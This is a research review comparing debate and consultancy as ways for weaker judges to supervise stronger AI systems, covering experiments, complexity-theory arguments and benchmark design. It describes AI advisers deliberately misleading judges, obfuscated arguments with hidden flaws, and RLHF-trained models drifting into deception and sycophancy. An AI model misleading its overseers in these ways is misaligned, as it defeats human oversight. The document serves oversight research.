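# Debate versus consultancy in mathematics, coding, logic and image reasoning

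## Debate, consultancy and the first tests on reading comprehension

Debate and consultancy are two ways to supervise an AI system that knows more or can do more than its supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge, who may question the system, decides whether to believe the answer. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model.

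Developers need such procedures because of how they train language models. People, or other models standing in for them, rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards answers that look right to them, whether or not they are. Researchers call the problem of supervising a model whose answers the raters can't reliably judge scalable oversight.

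Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to address this problem. Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, an equally able opponent can convincingly refute a debater's false claims, so training a system to win debates should push it towards claims that withstand refutation. The paper's only experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, so debate in natural language was still only a proposal.

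### One question under three procedures

Take a question that *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, prints as a sample. A character in a story, Syme, accepts a mission with another, Tate. Why? Keep two of the four printed answers: he needed a way back to Earth, or he felt he would collect a reward along the way. The second is correct. The judge has not read the story. (The details of the arguments below are invented.)

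In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, then chooses one. When the question is about a made-up character in an unfamiliar story, the judge's accuracy should be close to chance, and it serves as the baseline for measuring how much any form of help improves accuracy.

In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which answer the consultant must defend. Suppose the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, that Syme was stranded. The consultant, which can read the whole story, argues for this answer and quotes a line in which Syme misses home. The judge asks whether Syme ever talks about money. The consultant quotes another line about Earth and leaves out the page where he haggles over his share. After a few exchanges, the judge chooses an answer. The judge knows about the coin toss, so the consultant's support for an answer is not in itself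 evidence that the answer is correct.

In debate, two debaters with access to the story each defend one of the answers. They write their first speeches without seeing each other's. By the second round, the debater defending the reward has read the opponent's case and can quote the haggling. The judge still hasn't read the story but now has both passages and each side's explanation of why the other's passage matters less than it seems.

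Experimenters score consultancy by averaging the judge's accuracy when the consultant is assigned the right answer and when it is assigned the wrong one. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, which averages to 50%, no better than guessing. A judge can therefore score above 50% only by noticing which consultants are arguing for the wrong answer.

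### Why the baseline is a consultant who is wrong half the time

In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser who is instructed to mislead on half the questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on human approval. If the people giving approval can't distinguish true from false, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, and the model drifts into deception without being instructed to deceive. Researchers have documented early forms of this drift, such as sycophancy, where a model's answers match what people already think. In consultancy, the adviser is instructed to mislead from the start. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer,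 so the two accuracies are comparable.

Michael and colleagues concede that a model trained by RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Consultancy accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how well ordinary supervision works today. It measures how well a judge does with a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being honest, so a win for debate over consultancy shows only that debate beats that arrangement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, outside training, a person who questions one model before accepting its answer is also in the position of a consultancy judge. Whether a 50% chance of honesty is a fair assumption is disputed, and open consultancy, a variant that Fabien Roger described in 2024, lets the AI choose which answer to argue for.

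### A hidden story and a check on quotations

Almost all of the early evidence comes from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, mostly science-fiction stories, that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers read each text in full. Other annotators then tried each question with only 45 seconds of access to the text. The HARD subset, about half the total, consists of questions that most of these annotators got wrong but readers with unlimited time got right. On a sample of the hard questions, the majority vote of three readers with unlimited time was right 89.1% of the time.

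Questions like these are extractive question answering, in which passages quoted from a given text can support the answer. Pang and colleagues tried to write questions that skimming and keyword search couldn't answer, and annotators judged that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context. A debater can still find and quote from a passage of that length, however. *L-Eval* examined 20 of the stories and found that extracting paragraphs is enough to answer most of the questions.

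Debate researchers could use the dataset to make the debaters experts by showing the story to them but not to the judge, even if the debaters were no cleverer than the judge. This creates an information asymmetry, in which the AIs have information the judge lacks. In a capability gap, everyone has the same material but the AIs are better at the task. Research on scalable oversight mostly addresses capability gaps, but in 2023 information asymmetries were much easier to set up, because researchers needed only two copies of one model, one with the story and one without.

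Because the judge cannot see the story, a debater could invent passages without the judge knowing. Michael and colleagues had their web platform highlight verbatim excerpts in yellow. For AI debaters, researchers automated the check with a program that ignores punctuation and capitalization, looks for an exact match for each quotation in the story, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. Researchers instruct the judge to trust only verified quotations. The label shows only that the words occur in the story, so the judge must still decide whether they are relevant to the question.

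### The null results of 2022

The first attempts found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the passage. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the passage alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with the excerpts added, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments added. The excerpts therefore helped, while the arguments, if anything, lowered accuracy slightly. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or later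 gave up on them.

The two arguments in that experiment never referred to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals. It used ten new writers and 16 judges picked for their performance in a pilot, and the judges now had up to five minutes per judgement. Under the milder of two penalties for wrong answers, judges who saw excerpts but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments and 72.2% when the rebuttals were added, but these differences were not statistically significant. The paper concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension.

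That conclusion looks too broad in hindsight. The judges in both experiments could consult the passage, and the baseline already contained the excerpts. The two papers tested whether arguments help a reader who has the key quotations and a few minutes with the source, and apparently they don't. Neither compared two advocates with one. But the positive results show the same pattern, in which the quotations are useful and the arguments are dispensable, so the 2022 papers deserve more weight than later work tends to give them.

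### Two advocates against one

Michael and colleagues made two important changes. They removed the judge's access to the story entirely, and they compared debate with consultancy. Their 19 debaters were people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, because the researchers reasoned that skilled humans were a better proxy for future AI systems than the models of 2023. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Consultants got double both limits so that the judge received about as much material per round in both formats.

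The judge stated a probability after each round and chose when to stop. The score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of additional rounds the judge requested. A judge who stops immediately at 50–50 scores −1. Under the logarithmic score, judges get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence. The small penalty per round discourages them from prolonging the session until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

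Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so under this scoring rule a consultancy judge would have done better to declare 50–50 at the outset. Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistaken verdicts and found that in 52% of the consultancy errors the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, while in 46% of the debate errors the honest debater had overlooked something useful. More skilled participants would fix this problem in debate but worsen the one in consultancy.

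A ten-point gap at p = 0.04 is fairly weak evidence, and the data collection was uneven. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates had begun, and the pool of debaters changed over the same period. They ran partial controls for this. A bigger problem is that the gap disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing: judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 repeated its own quotations, engaged poorly with its opponent and lied unconvincingly. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Consultancy is a worst case only if the consultant can deceive the judge, which GPT-4 did poorly.

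At about the same time, Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, tried to improve weak debaters through training. Versions of Claude 2 wrote a single opening statement for each side, and reinforcement learning rewarded each statement by how far it moved a judge model towards its answer. The judge was trained alongside them on the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a "blind" judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, which suggests that the answer options alone contained clues to the correct answer. The margin over direct answering is modest, and the update includes no consultancy condition.

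Most people now cite the result from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo strengthened by best-of-16 sampling, in which the model wrote 16 candidate speeches and a second model picked the one it found most convincing. Like the judge, the second model had no access to the story. Debate and consultancy sessions both ran for three rounds, with transcripts capped at 900 words. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. The 60% figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so comparisons with the human judges' other two figures are less exact.

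Here AI debaters did beat AI consultants, with people judging and with models judging. The likeliest reason for the difference from the GPT-4 result a few months earlier is stronger arguing on both sides, though the two experiments differ in other ways as well. For model judges one can put the gap on a scale. Khan and colleagues take the distance between an unaided judge and a judge that has the full story, and ask what share of it a procedure recovers:

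(accuracy with the procedure − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the story − unaided accuracy)

With a model judge, debate recovers about 60% of the gap between the baseline accuracy of 48% and the full-story accuracy of 92.5%. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant, recovers only about 13%, calculated from the published figures as (54 − 48) / (92.5 − 48).

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, for instance by choosing each speech from more candidates. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. They explain that models fresh from RLHF already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so selecting for persuasiveness improves the false arguments more, and in consultancy no opponent rebuts them. This result is more directly relevant to training than the headline accuracies are,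 because training against a judge's verdicts also rewards persuasiveness.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the effect of rebuttal from the effect of hearing both sides. It compares debate with ordinary consultancy and with double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants who argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. On the easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On the harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's gain over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides, and rebuttal added a few percentage points on the harder questions.

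### What the quotations were doing

There are two reasons to doubt that these results carry over to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. The first is that these judges could understand the text but didn't have it, so a well-chosen excerpt could immediately supply what they were missing. Seeing another line of a proof doesn't help someone who can't follow the proof.

The second is the verified quotation. Khan and colleagues tested both procedures with quotations only, with arguments only, and with the usual mixture, using GPT-4-Turbo as expert and judge. Arguments alone gave lower accuracy than the mixture, because an expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Quotations alone gave much higher accuracy than the mixture, so letting the experts argue in their own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. They kept the arguments anyway, since that is closer to how people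 would use such a system. When they surveyed their human judges partway through the project, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly, which was the most common fault.

Accuracy drops without quotations under both procedures, but the comparison doesn't show whether debate would also lose its lead over consultancy. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect other subjects to need their own equivalent of the quotation tool, and suggest simulators for mathematics.

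An appendix to the same paper reports tests of debate without hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best ordinary way of prompting a single model on nine of ten standard benchmarks. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, Claude 2 did no better than when it answered directly on tasks such as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The team suspected that the weaker model was a poor judge of arguments. They also noticed that a judge who sees the whole problem can ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, and that debaters assigned a wrong answer in these subjects often conceded, because it is hard to argue for one convincingly. These were side experiments with no training and models now several generations old, and the paper recommends trying again with better models. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs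 judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks and found little or no advantage for debate over direct answering outside the hidden-text setting.

Debate could fail to beat direct answering and still beat consultancy, since the two are different baselines. The case that two advocates serve a judge better than one is fairly strong for reading comprehension with verified quotations and capable debaters. Mathematics, code, logic and most questions about images involve no story hidden from the judge, and usually no quotation that a program can verify. The reading comprehension results therefore leave open whether debate still beats consultancy when there is nothing to quote.

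## Why a second adviser should help where reasoning can be checked

Arguments in mathematics, logic and code proceed in steps, and a judge who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to check one step. In theory, this is why debate should work better than consultancy. An opponent who knows where an argument goes wrong can show the judge the faulty step, whereas a consultant defending a wrong answer will steer the judge away from it.

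### The complexity analogy

*AI safety via debate* makes the idea precise with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. The judge is represented by a computer program H that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The advisers have unlimited computing power. Each arrangement of judge and advisers corresponds to a class of yes-or-no questions q that the judge can answer correctly.

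A judge without advisers computes H(q). The questions that such a program can answer make up the class P, including whether a list of numbers adds up to a stated total.

One adviser can give the judge a proof x to check. The answer to a question q is yes if there is some x that the judge would accept, written H(q, x) = 1. Questions of this kind make up the class NP. Sudoku on a very large grid is an example. Nobody knows a fast way to fill in every such grid, but anyone can quickly check a finished one.

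With two advisers, Alice offers x, and Bob, who wants the judge to say no, replies with y. Alice can win only if she has an x for which the judge still says yes whatever Bob replies, so the answer is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 ("there is an x such that for every y the judge says yes"). Further rounds add more moves and replies. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, the judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. A written proof would have to cover every reply the second player might make, but two perfect players can settle the question in a single game, and the judge needs only the rules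 and the final score.

Most computer scientists believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a judge of debates can settle questions that a judge of written proofs can't. Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

### A wrong total for 1,024 numbers

Their worked example is a dispute about how many prime numbers lie below a given number, where each step halves the disputed range. The same method is easier to follow with addition.

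Suppose an AI adds up 1,024 numbers and gets the wrong total because it misread one of them. The judge has time for a few short sums and can look up one number in the list. The AI must first state the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512, and the judge checks that these add up to the claimed total. If they do, at least one of the two totals is wrong. A second AI, acting as the opponent, has added up the list itself and says which. The AI must then divide that half into two groups of 256 numbers and state the total of each, and so on. After 10 steps the dispute is about a single number, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge looks it up and finds the error, having done only ten additions.

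If the AI's total had been right, all its partial totals could have been right too. An opponent who falsely accused it of an error would then have ended up disputing a number that the list confirms, and would have lost.

A judge with only a consultant can ask for the same partial totals, but has no second adviser to say which half is wrong. The consultant can put the whole error in one half each time and state the other correctly. A judge who guesses which half to check is right half the time at each step, so the chance of finding the error after ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In assigned consultancy, where the consultant defends a wrong total half the time, a judge who accepts every total unless this questioning exposes an error is right in (1 + 1/1,024)/2 of cases, or about 50.05%, while the debate judge is always right.

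The size of this gap depends on the length of the argument. If one step of a four-step solution is faulty, a judge who picks a step at random finds the fault a quarter of the time, and could instead check all four. So the theory predicts a large advantage for debate only when the argument is much longer than the judge can check, and many exam-style questions don't need arguments that long.

The benefit also depends on how reliably the opponent picks the half that contains the error. If the opponent picks the wrong half even once, the AI can tell the truth from then on and win. An opponent that is right 99% of the time at each step reaches the error in 90% of debates. This falls to 60% of debates at 95% accuracy per step, and to 11% at 80%. At 50%, the opponent is guessing, and the judge is no better off than with a lone consultant.

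The judge can settle a debate by checking one disputed step, without understanding the whole argument. *AI safety via debate* gives the example of a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to whether the free functor must be unique, given that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who doesn't know what any of these terms mean can still see whether the conclusion follows. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a similar example for code in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A reviewing AI claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the AI that wrote the code traces through the function. The reviewer objects to one call to a software library, and the writer cites the library's documentation.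 The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version.

### What one adviser can do with a random check

The comparison with NP understates what consultancy can do, because the judge can question the consultant. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier who can make random choices and question a single prover can settle every problem in PSPACE (a result usually written as IP = PSPACE). In principle, one adviser can therefore be as useful as two.

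The protocol rewrites the computation in terms of polynomials so that an error can be caught without searching for it. Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at only a few points, so checking a single random point will probably expose a false claim about one.

For example, suppose a lone consultant multiplies two 32-by-32 matrices, A and B, and gets one of the 1,024 entries in the result C wrong. A judge who recomputes one entry at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error. Freivalds' test is much more likely to find it. The judge picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. If C is wrong anywhere, the two differ with a probability of at least 1/2, because multiplying by r combines entries from across the matrix. The test also takes far less work than multiplying the matrices.

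*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, sets out what a person needs in order to rely on a lone adviser in this way. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the adviser answers. The person must carry out each check correctly with a known minimum probability, and must have time for enough checks. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the smallest chance that the person executes it correctly. Then a false claim passes any one check with probability at most

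q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q̄, and the person rejects the claim if any check fails. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the adviser's strategy.

If δ = 5% and the person never makes a mistake, Freivalds' test has q = 1/2 and five passed checks are enough. For the list of 1,024 numbers, q is 1,023/1,024 and the person needs 3,067 passed checks, about three times the work of adding up the list. More checks also make it more likely that a true claim fails because of human error. In the paper's matrix example, which assumes certain rates of human error, five random checks accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. The corresponding bounds for multiplying the matrices directly are 6.2% and 94%, so only the random checks meet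 the 5% target.

Single-prover methods such as Shamir's need a problem with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE fails once the computation consults a black box, which is something one can query but not look inside, such as human judgement or a web search. The PSPACE result for debate still holds then. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one adviser is still enough in two special cases. In one, the outcome stays the same even if a small share of the black box's answers are wrong, so spot checks suffice. In the other, the black box is itself a low-degree polynomial, and the judge needs a single query. They also cite a proof that no single-prover method works in general. If the outcome depends on all of the black box's answers, the judge has to check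 them all, as with a list of 1,024 arbitrary numbers that the judge can only look up one at a time.

In principle, a single adviser could do what two can in formal mathematics and logic, the subjects that look best suited to debate, because their definitions are exact. The argument that a second adviser is indispensable is stronger where some steps call for human judgement, such as whether a program does what its user wanted. This distinction matters less in practice, because judges in consultancy experiments ask questions in ordinary language, and those questions have no known chance of exposing a wrong answer. Unless the procedure includes a proper random check, a judge with only one consultant still has to guess which half of the argument to check.

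### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate also depends on demanding conditions. Chen and colleagues object that it needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. The theory assumes debaters trained to equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy, but most experiments have used models not trained to debate. It also assumes that the judge gets the final step right, and real judges sometimes don't. *AI safety via debate* mentions belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and leaves open whether human judges are good enough.

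Debate may fail even with a good judge and a well-trained opponent. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people, with human judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

Their simplest illustration is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes, has any prime factor smaller than itself. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it, so there are none. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split either range again. Tracing the error to a single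 factor takes about a thousand halvings, and the honest debater has to guess at nearly all of them. So the honest debater knows for certain that the answer is wrong but, like a judge hearing a lone consultant, can't find the error.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. The physics questions worried them more. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying, and their method is quite general. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually this produces either a true claim to defend or many plausible false ones to build on.

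The judge can't simply dismiss long arguments whose flaw nobody can point to, because honest arguments look much the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments that each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of such a claim to favour the honest side. Mathematics has this problem too, since mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years.

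Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. This class is NP with a judge who may toss coins, so it is roughly what the judge could have verified from one adviser's written proof. A second adviser no longer extends the range of questions the judge can settle, but it can still reduce how much of the proof the judge has to check.

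### Writing the argument out in full

Doubly-efficient debate, the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, works within that limit and takes full advantage of the saving. It is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. One debater writes out the entire argument, step by step. The other points to an alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that location. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Because the argument has no unexplored branches, an opponent can check all of it for flaws in about the time it took to write.

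A second theorem covers steps on which people disagree. In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out as flawed. It must state how likely a person is to agree, say 3/4. If the other AI objects, a group of human raters judges the question, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the final answer. The method therefore saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of T. Formal proofs and program traces don't need this theorem, because each step is either right or wrong.

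The case for debate requires that a full written argument exists, that people can check every step of it, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. For code, the writer would have to document how and why every piece works. An AI may also reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version people could judge may then be far too long for the AI to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong on some steps.

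### Estimates in place of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to splitting claims into parts, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. In the last round, the judge compares the estimate with human judgement. The prover's reward is proportional to the error in the estimates, provided it named the direction of the error correctly.

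Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true, which leaves the original claim no chance of being right. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the 90% estimate is off by only a tenth and the prover gains very little. The estimator can therefore do well by admitting ignorance, which loses under the older rules.

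The paper proves that, in this game, an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's average reward close to a value proportional to how often its answers are right, whatever the prover does. It also proves that an honest prover can secure a fixed positive reward against any estimator, but only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An honest prover with only unstable arguments loses, so the method fails by rejecting true answers rather than by accepting false ones. These results hold on average over many questions,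 and they require training to bring both sides to equilibrium. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after an error was found in the main theorem of an earlier version. The paper includes no experiments.

The stability condition is poorly suited to mathematics. In a proof where every step is necessary, one wrong step out of q ruins the conclusion, so ρ equals q. The reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with every round. If a sum of 1,024 numbers is split in two ten times, the reward shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰, and training would need on the order of 1,024 debates to get one useful signal, no better than the blind search. Code can do better if the prover supplies many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive. The paper suggests requiring proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using debate only for claims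 that a computer can't check.

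## Turning mathematics, code, logic and image problems into a test

To compare debate with consultancy on tasks with no story to hide from the judge, an experimenter needs problems with known right answers that the AIs can solve and the judge often can't. The experimenter must also decide which answers to show the judge and how to check whether those answers are right. These choices can affect the judge's measured accuracy as much as the choice between debate and consultancy.

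### Two answers written in advance

The two-answer format of the reading-comprehension experiments is easy to apply to multiple-choice exams. The experimenter keeps the right answer and picks a wrong one at random. Kenton and colleagues did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* for several sets of exam questions, including MMMU, whose college-level questions come with images. For school mathematics and formal logic they had no wrong answers to pick from, so they made their own.

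They started from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems with numerical answers. Google's model Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem. Kenton and colleagues ran the programs and kept one whose result matched the stored answer and one whose result didn't. They call these pairs GSM8KQA, and the set covers both mathematics and coding in their study. Here is an invented item of the same kind. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20, and gives away half of the rest. How many rolls are left? The first program is:

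```
rolls = 4 * 12
rest = rolls - 20
answer = rest / 2
```

The second is:

```
rolls = 4 * 12
given_away = rolls / 2
answer = rolls - 20 - given_away
```

The first program correctly returns 14. The second returns 4 because it takes half of all the rolls instead of half of the rest. In a debate, a different AI defends each program. The judge can't run the programs, but even with both outputs, the judge would still have to work out which number answers the question.

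The wrong programs contain mistakes that a model really made, so they tend to be more plausible than a random number would be. But a problem can supply a pair only if the 32 programs include both a right and a wrong one, so problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro always or never solved would drop out. The label depends only on the result, so a program with two errors that cancel out counts as right. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the four judges in the study, so it was choosing between programs it had written.

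For logic, Kenton and colleagues used PrOntoQA, a set of computer-generated puzzles that each list some premises, ask whether a statement follows from them, and come with a correct chain of deductions. To make a wrong answer, they swapped "is" and "is not" throughout the chain. Suppose the premises are that Rex is a dog, every dog is a mammal and every mammal is warm-blooded, and the question is whether Rex is warm-blooded. The right answer is "Rex is a dog. Every dog is a mammal. Rex is a mammal. Every mammal is warm-blooded. Rex is warm-blooded." The wrong answer begins "Rex is not a dog. Every dog is not a mammal." Its first sentence contradicts the first premise, so a judge can reject it by comparing two sentences, without following the deduction.

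Kenton and colleagues also built two tasks from GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In one, the AIs and the judge see only the question and two answers, so any advantage the AIs have comes from knowing more science. In the other, the AIs also see an expert's explanation of the right answer, which they can quote but the judge can't read. For example, a chemistry question might ask which of two products a reaction forms. A debater with the explanation can quote the expert's remark that a bulky base removes the more accessible hydrogen, while a debater without it has to know this already, and no program can verify the claim.

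The GPQA pair is useful because it compares a capability gap with an information asymmetry on the same questions. But it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding a text. The explanation also gives the AIs the right answer, and an AI assigned the wrong answer has to find support in a text written to explain the right one.

These tasks cover only a narrow part of the subjects they represent. The coding task, GSM8KQA, involves reading a few lines of arithmetic, without software libraries, a large codebase or any dispute about what the user wanted. The logic task, PrOntoQA, involves following a short chain of simple sentences. The theoretical case for a second adviser depends on arguments too long for the judge to check, but a careful judge can check every step of these tasks. The study also limited each speech to 150 words. Whether or not debate helps on these tasks, the results are therefore weak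 evidence of how well it would work in a dispute over a 10,000-line program.

Model judges shown two answers side by side also often favour one because of its position, whether first or second. Khan and colleagues recommended asking the judge each question twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which doubles the number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was stronger in debate than in the other procedures, but that randomising the order gave about the same average accuracy as judging both orders.

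### Answers the AI writes itself

The judge is given two answers and knows that exactly one is right, so it can succeed by finding the better one or by ruling one out. A person supervising an AI has no such guarantee, because the AI's answer may be wrong, and a second AI's answer may also be wrong.

In a February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako let the AIs write their own answers to programming tasks and grid puzzles. In one of their formats, two AIs each wrote an answer, and the judge could accept both, reject both, or accept only one. In the example of the baker's rolls, one AI might answer 4, while the other forgets that the baker gave away half of the rest and answers 28. Both answers are wrong, but a judge looking for the better one will accept one of them. A format that makes the judge choose between two answers can't reveal this kind of failure, which is one of the most important for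 supervision.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a simpler arrangement, proposer-critic debate. One AI, the proposer, writes and defends an answer. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The consultancy baseline has the same proposer but no critic. Both procedures start from the same written answer, so a difference in the judge's accuracy can't come from the proposer happening to write a better answer in one of them.

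When the AI writes the answers, the chance that an answer is correct is also no longer 50%. *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports proposer accuracy between 55% and 78%. A judge who accepts every answer is right as often as the proposer, and so can score up to 78% without checking anything. Scores from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

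An experimenter who assigns wrong answers spreads them evenly over easy and hard questions, but an AI's own mistakes fall mostly on questions it finds hard, which the judge will probably find hard too. The AI may also believe the wrong answer it argues for. I expect these mistakes to be harder to catch than assigned wrong answers, and they are closer to what a supervisor faces.

### Measuring the gap between the AI and the judge

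The most direct way to check for a capability gap is to have the AI and the judge each work alone on the same problems and compare how many they solve. Elasky and colleagues did this for five pairs of models on two tasks. CodeContests+ contains programming competition problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 contains puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right.

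| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| CodeContests+ | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 |
| CodeContests+ | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 |

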